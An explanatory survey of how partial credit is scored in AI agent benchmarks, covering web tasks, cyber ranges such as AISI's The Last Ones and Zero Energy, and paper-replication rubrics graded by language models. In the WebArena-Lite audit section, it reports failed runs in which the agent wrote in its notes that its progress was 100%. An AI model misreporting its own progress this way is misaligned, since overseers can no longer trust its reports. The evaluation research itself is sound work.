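| Agent | Success rate | Successful checkpoints | Checkpoint fraction | Step fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (Claude Opus 4.7) | 2.7% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
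| GPT-5.5, text and screenshots | 0 | 21.8% | 49.5% | 46.7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 0 | 21.6% | 45.4% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 0 | 20.6% | 41.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text and screenshots | 0 | 16.7% | 42.5% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, text only | 0 | 12.6% | 31.1% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text only | 0 | 6.4% | 17.0% | 13.6% |

The choice among the three partial measures changes the agents' scores much more than their ranking. Comet scores 35% on the first measure and 70% on the second, but only the fourth and fifth agents change places. The ranking is less stable for the 25 document tasks alone, where Atlas is second by successful checkpoints and fifth by step fraction. With so few tasks, the gaps between the middle-ranked agents are too small to rely on.

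The success rate hardly ranks the agents. Comet finished three of the 110 tasks and the other six agents finished none, a difference that could easily be chance. On the partial-credit measures, Comet leads the next agent by 14 to 21 points.

Every agent scores lower on the step fraction than on the checkpoint fraction, even though the paper ranks the step fraction as its loosest partial measure. The step fraction gives more weight to checkpoints with many steps, so agents must be doing worse on those. A single mistake can also cause many steps to fail. KNOWS includes variations on a set of seed tasks, and 84 of Comet's 124 failures on checks of a file's structure came from one seed task, where Comet made a deck without the requested slides.

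A moderate partial score doesn't mean that the work is usable. One of Comet's slide decks had a checkpoint fraction of 0.54 and a step fraction of 0.59, but it was a visual mess, according to the benchmark's paper. Its share of successful checkpoints was only 0.14. That share seems closest to the value of the work, because a person can keep a finished title slide or table. The checkpoint and step fractions preserve more evidence about ability, but they are risky to combine with a low pass mark, such as the 60% that *AgencyBench* (2026) uses for its own tasks. With that pass mark, the deck would have come within about a step of passing.

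### When the grader is wrong

An expert checked 100 of the KNOWS grading programs' verdicts on single steps and agreed with 82. Such errors affect complete success much more than partial scores. If the programs wrongly failed 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, a perfect piece of work with 25 steps would have an average step fraction of 0.95 but only a 28% chance of counting as a success. Grading errors may therefore explain some of the zeros in the table. The researchers made a correct example for every task, and each one passes every step, but they had used the same examples to find and fix errors in the grading programs.

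*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often official verdicts of failure are wrong. GPT-5.5 attempted all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks, which take place on copies of shopping, forum, software-development and map websites, once in each of four settings. The model kept notes on its progress in all four settings, and in two it also received written guidance on how to do such tasks. Reviewers then checked every official failure against screenshots, records of the agent's actions and the state of the website.

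| Setting | Official successes | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guidance | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps, no guidance | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 |

The reviewers overturned 47 of the 468 official failures, or 10%, which raised the success rate in the best setting from 30.9% to 38.2%. Common causes were correct answers in an unexpected format and successful changes to a website that the official check missed. Because the reviewers didn't look at official successes, they could only raise the scores. If the grader also accepted some bad runs, it made more errors than the audit found, and the true success rates are lower than the corrected ones.

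The corrections also changed how much guidance appeared to help. With 15 steps, guidance made no difference according to the official verdicts but added three successes after review. With 25 steps, the corrections reduced its benefit from eight tasks to six. Neither corrected difference is statistically significant.

Partial credit reduces the damage from a wrong verdict but doesn't show that the verdict was wrong. In one task, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It found a time of about three hours and 24 minutes but gave its final answer in an invalid format. In another, it entered the dates for a sales report and stopped without running the report. A fraction score could easily give both attempts the same high mark, even though the agent browsed correctly in the first and left the work incomplete in the second.

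### Work that an agent undoes

Gan and colleagues also followed the agent's progress within a run. They divided each task into a few subgoals based on the instruction and the official grading rule, usually with equal weights. Progress after step *t* is

P(t) = subgoals met after step t ÷ subgoals in the task

A subgoal counts only if the recorded change to the website contains evidence for it. Unlike the progress rate in AgentBoard, the progress score can fall. If an agent fills in a form correctly and then overwrites one of the fields, it loses credit for that field. The audit therefore records both the current progress and the highest progress reached so far.

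Suppose an agent has to book a flight with the right date, cabin and seat, and then pay. It selects all three correctly, which gives a progress of 0.75. Then it reloads the page, which resets the date and the seat, and pays without noticing. We could score this run in three ways:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Subgoals met at the end | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Most subgoals met at any one time | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
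| Subgoals met at some time during the run | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.00 |

The last rule gives full marks to a run in which the booking was never right. The customer has paid for the wrong flight and would probably have preferred an agent that did nothing. To measure the value of the work, an evaluation should score the final state, as OSWorld 2.0 does.

The best state an agent reaches is more useful than its final state as evidence of ability. Unlike an agent that never finds the booking page, one that completes a booking and then spoils it may only need to learn when to stop. Gan and colleagues record the step at which the task was first complete and how many further actions the agent took, which helps identify such cases.

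However, a best-state score also rewards an agent for reaching correct states by chance. Suppose a task consists of setting four switches, and an agent sets them all at random ten times. On average, half of the switches are right at the end, but the agent has a 48% chance of getting all four right at some point, and its average best-state score is 0.86. Extra steps can raise this score but never lower it, so best-state scores are comparable only between agents with the same step limit. They can also hide instability. In AgentBoard, GPT-4's progress on web tasks rose early and then levelled off, but because the score can't fall, the curve would look the same if the agent had kept breaking and repairing its work.

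*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) scores each conversation between a user and an agent by the progress at the final turn, then takes the highest score from several conversations. Damage within a conversation still counts against the agent. As with pass@k, the result is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt was best.

In the WebArena-Lite audit, few failed runs had completed the task at an earlier point. The reviewers assigned one main cause to each of the 102 remaining failures in the best setting. They attributed at most one to the agent continuing after it had completed the task, and 32 to repeated scrolling up and down. They also measured the highest progress in 40 of the failures that ran out of steps. The average was 56%, and eight runs reached at least 80%, but none reached 100%. Scoring runs by their best state instead of their final state would therefore have had almost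 no effect on the success rate, although it could still raise partial scores.

These figures are based on the reviewers' evidence. The agent's own account would have been less reliable, because in seven of the 102 failed runs the agent wrote in its notes that its progress was 100%.

### Parts that depend on earlier parts

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a benchmark of 701 tasks with an average of about seven subtasks each. The agent does each subtask in a separate session and needs information from earlier sessions. For example, it might buy a camera in the first session and have to choose a lens that fits it in the second.

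The benchmark reports a success rate and two progress scores. The hard progress score is the share of subtasks the agent gets completely right. The soft progress score, reported for group travel plans, gives each subtask credit for the share of its constraints that the agent satisfies.

The first three agents below receive the full record of earlier sessions. The fourth uses GPT-5.1-mini and looks up earlier sessions with a keyword search.

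| Agent | Shopping: success | Shopping: hard progress | Travel: hard progress | Travel: soft progress | Web search: success | Web search: hard progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 1% | 58% | 0% | 52% | 6% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 76% | 1% | 62% | 7% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 79% | 6% | 44% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1-mini with keyword search | 0% | 56% | 1% | 45% | 28% | 9% |

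In shopping, every agent gets more than half of the purchases right but rarely completes the full set of six products. If GPT-5.1-mini had an independent 58% chance of getting each purchase right, it would complete 3.8% of the sets, but it completed 1%. The same calculation gives 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 12%. The likely reason is that later purchases are harder. He and colleagues found that agents' success declines from one subtask to the next. A few weak stages lower the chance of completing a set more than they lower the average.

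In travel planning, no agent in the table completed a single task, and the two progress scores put different agents first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on hard progress with 6% but comes last on soft progress. Gemini 3 Flash satisfied more constraints than Claude but rarely satisfied all of one traveller's. Someone who needs finished plans would choose Claude, while someone willing to correct the plans might choose Gemini. Of the three measures, only soft progress clearly separates GPT-5.1-mini from Gemini.

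In web search, the success rate is higher than the progress score. With keyword search, GPT-5.1-mini succeeded on 28% of the tasks, but its hard progress was only 9%. This is possible because success in web search depends only on the last subtask, the question that contains all the conditions. An agent can therefore succeed after failing most of the earlier questions, much as agents in the tests by Højmark and colleagues skipped checkpoints and still reached the answer. The hard progress score understates how useful such a run is. In shopping and travel, by contrast, the whole set or plan must be right, so MemoryArena's average success rate over all its task types combines two definitions of success.

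When parts of a task depend on each other, it is hard to decide how much credit a later part should get after an earlier mistake. MemoryArena's shopping tasks fix one correct product for each purchase in advance. An agent that buys the wrong camera and then a lens that fits it would get no credit for either. If it instead bought the lens meant for the right camera, it would get credit for a lens it couldn't use.

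In WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues use a stricter rule. They link the criteria of each task in a graph, and a criterion fails if one it depends on fails. If the lens depended on the camera, they would give no credit for either lens. This keeps agents from earning points for parts that are useless without the rest, but one early mistake can lose the agent nearly the whole score, even if it did everything afterward correctly. To measure ability, it would be better to give the agent the right camera and test separately whether it can choose the lens.

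## Security exercises: milestones along one path

In many security exercises, an agent that fails at one stage can't reach the later ones, so nobody has to decide what later work is worth after an earlier mistake. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has to get into a prepared computer and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In a cyber range, it has to take over a whole simulated network. The designers usually build in one route, and each stage gives the agent something it needs for the next, such as a password.

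Partial credit is simple to record when milestones lie on a single path, because the furthest milestone reached fully describes how far the run got. Ten such milestones allow only 11 patterns of success and failure, compared with 1,024 for ten checkpoints that an agent can reach in any order.

### DeepRed

In April 2026, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* introduced DeepRed, a benchmark of ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty from a public training site. The agent works on one virtual machine, attacks another, and can take at most 60 actions per run. In preliminary tests, no agent found the final flag in any challenge, so binary scoring would have given every agent zero.

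The researchers took their checkpoints from writeups, the step-by-step solutions that people publish online. They turned each writeup into a sequence of observable results, such as recovering a password or gaining a first login, and gave credit for each result regardless of which tool the agent used. All checkpoints counted equally.

Marking a run by hand took several hours at first and a little under one hour with practice, so the researchers automated it. One language model summarises the log of the run, and a second reads the summary and marks each checkpoint as reached or not. To test these labels, four people marked 60 runs by hand, with two people marking each run. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 between the human markers and 0.72 between the humans and the best of 12 model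 pairings, which used Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge.

The choice of summariser greatly affected the results. With summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast, the same judge's kappa was −0.26, and the other three judges' kappas were also below zero. The paper attributes this to poor summaries losing or distorting the evidence. Lost evidence alone should bring kappa down to about zero, so these summaries were probably misleading as well as incomplete.

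A kappa of 0.72 may also overstate the quality of the labels, because most agents reach the early checkpoints and few reach the late ones. Suppose a challenge has five checkpoints, and agents reach the first in 80% of runs, the second in 30% and each of the others in 5%. If the calculation pools all the checkpoints, a judge that ignored the run and always credited only the first checkpoint would get a kappa of 0.63. A stricter test would measure agreement on the furthest checkpoint reached within each challenge. The single path also allows a check on the judge that needs no extra labels. If the judge marks a later checkpoint as reached and an earlier one as missed, either a label is wrong or the challenge has a second route.

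The benchmark covered ten models, with three runs per model on each challenge:

| Model | Checkpoints reached | Reported range | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 35% | 29–44% | 57 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 22% | 19–25% | 60 |
| Devstral 2512 | 21% | 16–27% | 53 |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 20% | 19–22% | 60 |
| Palmyra X5 | 20% | 14–25% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 13–18% | 49 |
| Nova-2 Lite | 13% | 12–16% | 55 |
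| Grok Code Fast 1 | 12% | 10–16% | 23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 12% | 10–13% | 31 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 5% | 3–10% | 44 |

Only the top model is clearly separate from the one below it. The researchers left out any model that cost more than $10 per million output tokens, so the table doesn't show what the strongest agents of the time could do. The average across models ranged from 25% on the easiest challenge to 10% on the hardest.

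The scores reflect both skill and persistence. Grok Code Fast 1 stopped after 23 actions on average, well short of the limit. But extra actions often achieved little, because agents made most of their progress in their first 20 actions and then tended to repeat failed commands or start again. Some gained an ordinary user's access and searched for the flag without first getting the administrator access they needed.

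### When a subtask is also a hint

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, gives a different kind of partial credit. It divides each of 40 competition challenges into subtasks and presents them to the agent as a series of questions. The agent has a limited number of actions and one answer for each question, then gets the next question whether or not its answer was right.

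Zhang and colleagues report three scores. Unguided performance is 1 if the agent finds the flag without seeing the subtask questions. Subtask-guided performance is 1 if it finds the flag after working through them. Subtask performance is the share of questions it answers correctly. In their example, the last of five questions asks for the flag. GPT-4o missed the second question and answered the other four correctly, so it scored 0.8 on subtask performance and 1 on subtask-guided performance.

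The third question named the file containing a certain weakness, which was the answer to the second question, so the agent continued from a point it had not reached by itself. Under DeepRed's rule, an agent that got stuck at the same place would score 0.2, for one checkpoint out of five. Cybench's 0.8 is the share of stages the agent can handle when told what to look for, while a DeepRed score is how far it gets alone. Averaging or comparing the two kinds of score would make no sense.

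The guided version has an advantage for measuring ability because it tests the late stages even when an agent fails an early one, whereas such a run in DeepRed gives no information about them. But the guided score is a poor predictor of what an agent will do alone, because choosing what to look for is often the hard part. Running both modes, as Cybench does, shows how much of an agent's failure comes from not knowing where to look.

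### Steps reached and networks taken

The best-known series of results on whole networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack path has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

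In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the path. It did so in three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

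In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 also completed roughly 11 steps. By that month, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the path on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

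| Model | Released or tested | Average steps, of 32 | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | nearly 32 | |

AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, its hardest so far, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes in twelve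 runs rule out a success rate below about 78% at 95% confidence.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, given this result, partial credit cannot distinguish the two Astra models, though they still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

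### Whether the step counts gave warning

Until April 2026, every model would have scored zero on The Last Ones under binary scoring. But the number of steps completed rose from about 11 in November, a third of the path, to 16 in February, half of it. A warning threshold at the halfway point would have given about two months' notice before the first completed run, and a threshold at one third would have given nearly five.

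They would have had trouble predicting when the first run would finish. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and got about five steps further on average. A straight line through those two averages reaches 32 in about October 2026. The first completed runs came six months earlier, partly because the average reaches 32 only if every run finishes. Since a warning is needed before the first run finishes, the best run so far would be a better early sign than the average.

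The average is also a poor measure of how often an agent finishes, since an average of 16 out of 32 steps is compatible with any completion rate from zero to 50%. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, an agent averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of runs, and one averaging 22 would finish about 46%. The actual rates were zero for Opus 4.6 and 30% for Mythos Preview. Ten runs are too few to rule out luck, but both rates are lower than these estimates, as we would expect if some steps, particularly later ones, were much harder than the rest.

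The April average gives less advance warning of completion than it seems to, because most of the rise from 16 to 22 steps came from runs that finished. Mythos Preview's ten runs covered about 220 steps, and the three finished runs account for 96 of them. The other seven averaged about 17.7 steps, less than two more than Opus 4.6.

The change was more abrupt on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, but when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, it succeeded every time. Sol's score on The Last Ones was already nearly complete, so it couldn't show how close models were to completing a harder network. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

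Like the milestone scores, AISI's pass-or-fail measure did not predict that progress would speed up that spring. In February, AISI used a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend.

### A hard step in the middle

The sequential model of item response theory treats each run on such a path as one graded observation, the furthest milestone the run reached. The model allows steps to differ in difficulty, so it can represent a bottleneck.

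Suppose a path has ten milestones. Nine are easy, with a difficulty of −4, and the sixth is hard, with a difficulty of 4. The model then gives:

| Ability θ | Average milestone reached | Runs finished | Average for unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.5 | 0.1% | 3.5 |
| 0 | 4.8 | 1.5% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 12% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 88% | 5.0 |

The average rises more slowly around 5, although ability increases by the same amount from each row to the next, so an observer might think that progress had stalled. The average then climbs quickly because nearly every run that passes the hard milestone also finishes. From θ = 2 upward, the average is a mixture of runs stuck at 5 and runs that reached 10, so it gives the same information as the completion rate.

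At θ = 0, the furthest milestone an agent reaches gives about five times as much information about its ability as a pass-or-fail result, but at θ = 2 it gives only 9% more. Partial credit therefore helps when agents are approaching a bottleneck and adds almost nothing while they are getting through it.

The results for The Last Ones look somewhat like the lower rows, since Mythos Preview's unfinished runs stopped on average not far beyond Opus 4.6's. Averages can't prove that the runs stopped at the same place. A count of the runs that ended at each step would show whether they did, and would be more useful to publish than the average.

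A second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, gives a clearer example of a bottleneck. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the office-network sections, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, the newer version completed the range in three of ten runs. A low step count on such a path can reflect a single obstacle that has little to do with the skill the exercise is meant to test.

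AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the security skill for a step or because it can't keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks, which test one skill at a time, but fell behind it on the range. This hints that the long path requires something extra, although AISI treats its range results as the weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. A statistical model that gives each agent a single ability can't separate the two causes of a stall.

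### Other routes, luck and head starts

The first 16 of 32 steps may take much less or much more than half the effort, so counting steps equally can misrepresent an agent's progress. The sequential model can instead estimate how difficult each step is, but not for steps that no agent has yet reached, which are the ones a forecaster most needs to know about. Starting some runs from prepared positions further along the path would provide the missing data, but it would test the agent in a position it hadn't reached by its own work.

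The token limit causes another difficulty. AISI's agents can try a step many times, and their averages were still rising when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A run that ends at the limit has run out of tokens, which is different from failing the next step. An agent that uses many tokens on early steps also has fewer left for later ones, so its chances at successive steps aren't independent even if its ability stays the same.

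Milestones also depend on the route. If a writeup describes only one of several solutions, an agent that finds another could take the flag while missing checkpoints on the list. The DeepRed researchers saw no such case in the runs they checked by hand, but they recommend that tasks with several routes have a separate sequence of checkpoints for each. To do this, designers must know the routes. On Zero Energy, the agents found ways in that AISI had not planted, so a list written in advance could have missed them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* allows for branching by using attack trees, diagrams that record which conditions each stage depends on. But an agent's position on a tree is no longer a single number, and there may be no natural way to rank two agents on different branches.

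Luck matters more on a path than on a checklist, because an agent that gets past one obstacle by luck can then attempt all the later steps. If an agent usually stops at step 16 of 32, but in one run out of ten guesses its way past the obstacle and finishes, its average rises by 1.6 steps. DeepRed uses three runs per challenge, so if two runs stopped at the second of ten checkpoints and one reached the eighth, the agent's score on that challenge would be 40% instead of 20%. Memorised solutions can have a similar effect. DeepRed's checkpoints come from public writeups, which some of the models may have seen in training, although the researchers filtered known writeups out of the agents' web searches.

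An agent can start partway along the path by accident. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error on Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The completed runs are therefore good evidence about the rest of the path but weak evidence about getting in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Recording where GPT-5.6 Sol stops may also be useful, since Thesis9 reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

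## Research replication: weighted rubrics graded by a language model

Replicating a research paper rarely gives signs of progress as clear as those in a security exercise, where a stolen password either works or doesn't. An agent may write sensible code for four experiments, run two of them and get the published result in one. No simple program can check whether unfamiliar code carries out the method in the paper. Benchmarks therefore use long weighted lists of requirements, called rubrics, and a language model does most of the grading.

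### A tree of requirements

The main example is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. An agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it can't see the rubric or use the authors' code. It has to write everything from scratch, including a script that reproduces the results. The evaluators then run this script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

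Each rubric is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has replicated the paper's main contributions. It branches into requirements for the separate contributions, which divide further until an expert could check each final requirement, or leaf, in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves of three kinds. A code leaf passes if the program appears to implement some part of the method correctly, an execution leaf passes if the script ran that part, and a result leaf passes if the output matches a finding in the paper.

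The judge marks every leaf 1 or 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

branch score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors helped them decide what mattered and how much. The weights represent importance, not difficulty. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid.

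Suppose a paper compares a new training method with an older one on images (weight 3) and on text (weight 2). Submission A contains all the code, but its script runs none of it. Submission B fully replicates the text experiment but omits the image experiment.

| Leaf | Weight in its branch | Share of total | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: new method coded | 2 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Images: older method coded | 1 | 10% | 1 | 0 |
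| Images: both methods trained | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Images: reported gap appears | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Text: both methods coded | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Text: both methods trained | 1 | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Text: reported gap appears | 2 | 20% | 0 | 1 |

A scores 3/6 on images and 1/4 on text, so its total is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 5, or 40%. B scores 0 on images and 1 on text, which also gives 40%, but only B provides evidence about whether the paper's findings hold.

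### What a score of 40% means

Most of the credit in the first PaperBench results was of A's kind. These are some of the averages from early 2025, with the share of marks earned on each kind of leaf:

| Attempt | Total | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, unable to stop early | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
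| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The other four models scored 6% or less. The totals imply that code leaves carry somewhat more than half of the weight, so a model could score 40% without running anything. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the limit was 12 hours.

Starace and colleagues point out that a rubric made only of result leaves would be enough to define a replication. They added the other leaves so that scores would rise gradually. This makes sense for measuring ability, since o1 would have scored zero both times on result leaves alone. But it also means the total can rise a long way before an agent confirms any finding.

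The human comparison shows that even a score of 41.4% can include few of the marks for results. Eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning attempted four papers, with three people on each paper. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with 48 hours of work, these attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1, but they earned under 9% of the marks for results. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because their score comes from the best of three attempts and the model's seems to be an average. They could also use AI assistants.

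The model led for the first few hours, presumably while the people were still reading, but its score barely changed after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. A comparison that stopped after six hours would have put the model ahead.

A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code leaves and skips the run on a fresh machine, which cuts the cost of grading a submission from about $66 to $10. On this version, o1 scored 43.4%, close to its 43.3% on the code leaves of the full benchmark, so Code-Dev seems to measure that part well on average. But its correlation with the full score was only 0.48. Chance probably explains some of the weak correlation, since o1's scores on a single paper could range from 0 to 29% over three runs. Even so, a study that uses only Code-Dev, as *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) does, can't show that the code works, only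 that a judge approved of it.

### Newer scores

OpenAI has continued to use PaperBench to evaluate its own models. In December 2025, it reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had scored higher than any of its other models to date on a subset of ten papers.

The newest replication scores come from *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a separate benchmark from UniPat AI with a stricter grading rule. It has 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. Each task covers one key experiment and requires the field's specialist software. After a run, the evaluators delete all the outputs, rerun the submission from scratch and give credit only for what the rerun produces, so Submission A would score zero.

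Ten agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged between 27.5% and 59.1% on the weighted rubrics. A score above 90% counts as fully reproducing an experiment. The best agent reached that on 13 of the 93 tasks, and no agent reached it on 71. The averages aren't comparable with PaperBench's, because the tasks are narrower and the rule for credit is different. But 59% is easier to interpret here, because every mark is based on output from a second run.

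Rubrics on this scale also exist for the social sciences. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) has 3,128 checkpoints for 39 research claims, or about 80 per claim.

### How often the judge agrees with experts

Marking one PaperBench submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an automatic judge. It grades one leaf at a time, using the paper, the rubric and the files it ranks as most relevant. To test the judge, they marked partial replications of five papers by hand and compared their marks with the judge's on each leaf.

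PaperBench reports agreement as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement and random marking scored 0.49. The chosen judge, o3-mini, scored 0.83 overall. It was least reliable on code leaves (0.72), which provided most of the early agents' marks, and did better on execution leaves (0.82) and result leaves (0.94). The judge can't see the script's output when it marks a code leaf, and deciding whether code is correct without running it is hard for people too.

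The effect of these errors depends on which way they go. If *q* is the true share of leaves that a submission satisfies, the judge's score will on average be

judged score = s × q + f × (1 − q)

where *s* is the share of satisfied leaves that the judge passes and *f* is the share of unsatisfied leaves that it passes by mistake. With *s* at 0.83 and *f* at 0.17, a submission that deserves 10% gets 24% and one that deserves 90% gets 76%. The judge would shrink the gap between them from 80 points to 53.

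PaperBench's judge can't have made mistakes this evenly across submissions. One early agent got only 5% of the code marks, so the judge can't have passed 17% of the bad code in that agent's submissions. The errors probably occur mostly in partly correct submissions, which partial credit is supposed to tell apart.

The judge's random errors add much more uncertainty to a score when they are correlated than when they are independent. A PaperBench rubric has an average of 416 leaves. If the leaves had equal weights and the judge marked 17% of them wrong independently, its errors would add a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points to the score on one paper. But a judge that misreads one central file may get dozens of leaves wrong for the same reason. If the errors within a submission have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error rises to 12 points for one paper and 2.7 points for the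 average over 20. The standard errors that Starace and colleagues publish for these averages are all below one point, but they reflect only differences between repeated runs, not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

### Checkpoints compared with one overall verdict

A judge could instead read the whole record of a run and give one verdict, which would avoid the work of writing a rubric. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 200 long web tasks, such as planning a trip to 30 baseball stadiums. A language model used the agent's screenshots and actions to grade each of a task's roughly six checkpoints separately, and an existing judge gave the whole run a single pass or fail. People then checked 120 runs by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6.

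Agreement with the human marks, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 for single checkpoints and 0.85 for whether a run had met all of them. The holistic judge had a kappa of 0.51 and missed 30% of the runs that people passed, while the checkpoint method missed 3%.

Part of this advantage may come from the test's design, because the human graders marked the same checkpoints as the automatic judge. Both therefore used the same definition of success, which the holistic judge didn't have. The result is good evidence that a model can apply a written checklist much as people do, but weaker evidence that the checklist describes what a user would want.

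The choice of method affects the ranking as well as the scores:

| Model | Holistic judge: passed | All checkpoints met | Average checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.0% | 44.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.5% | 33.5% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 31.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.5% | 10.5% | 38.4% |

The holistic judge ranks Sonnet above GPT-5.4, while both checkpoint measures rank it below. The holistic judge gives the first three models lower scores than the checkpoints do and the last model a higher one, so adding a constant to its scores wouldn't correct them. Jang and colleagues collected human marks for only one model's runs, so it's unclear whether the checkpoint judge is equally accurate for the others.

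### Letting the judge abstain

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, from August 2026, uses one language model to write a checklist from the task's instructions and official tests before anyone has seen a run. Every item must quote the instructions word for word, and a program checks the quotation. A second model then marks each item yes, no or "abstain", using only the outputs and file contents in the log and not the agent's own claims. Because it can abstain, the second model doesn't have to guess when the log doesn't contain the answer.

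The score is the number of yes marks divided by the total number of yes and no marks. If a run gets five yes marks, one no and four abstentions, it scores 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, whereas counting the abstentions as failures would give 0.50. Leaving out abstentions is fair to an agent whose log is incomplete, but it could favour one that leaves little evidence of its mistakes. The method therefore reports both the score and the share of items the judge could decide.

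The checklist's scores agree moderately with other evidence. AUC is the chance that a run that passed the official tests scores higher than one that failed, with ties counting as half. It was 0.69 for the checklist and 0.62 for a holistic score. In a paired comparison, the checklist's advantage was 0.056, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.118, so it could be due to chance. People who compared two runs of the same task agreed with the checklist's ranking 73% of the time and with the holistic ranking 61% of the time.

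The human raters had trouble judging progress as well. When they saw only the logs, they gave failed runs an average of 7.9 out of 10 for progress and successful runs 8.9. Their ratings of overall progress agreed only moderately with one another (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The human ratings are therefore an uncertain target for the checklist to match.

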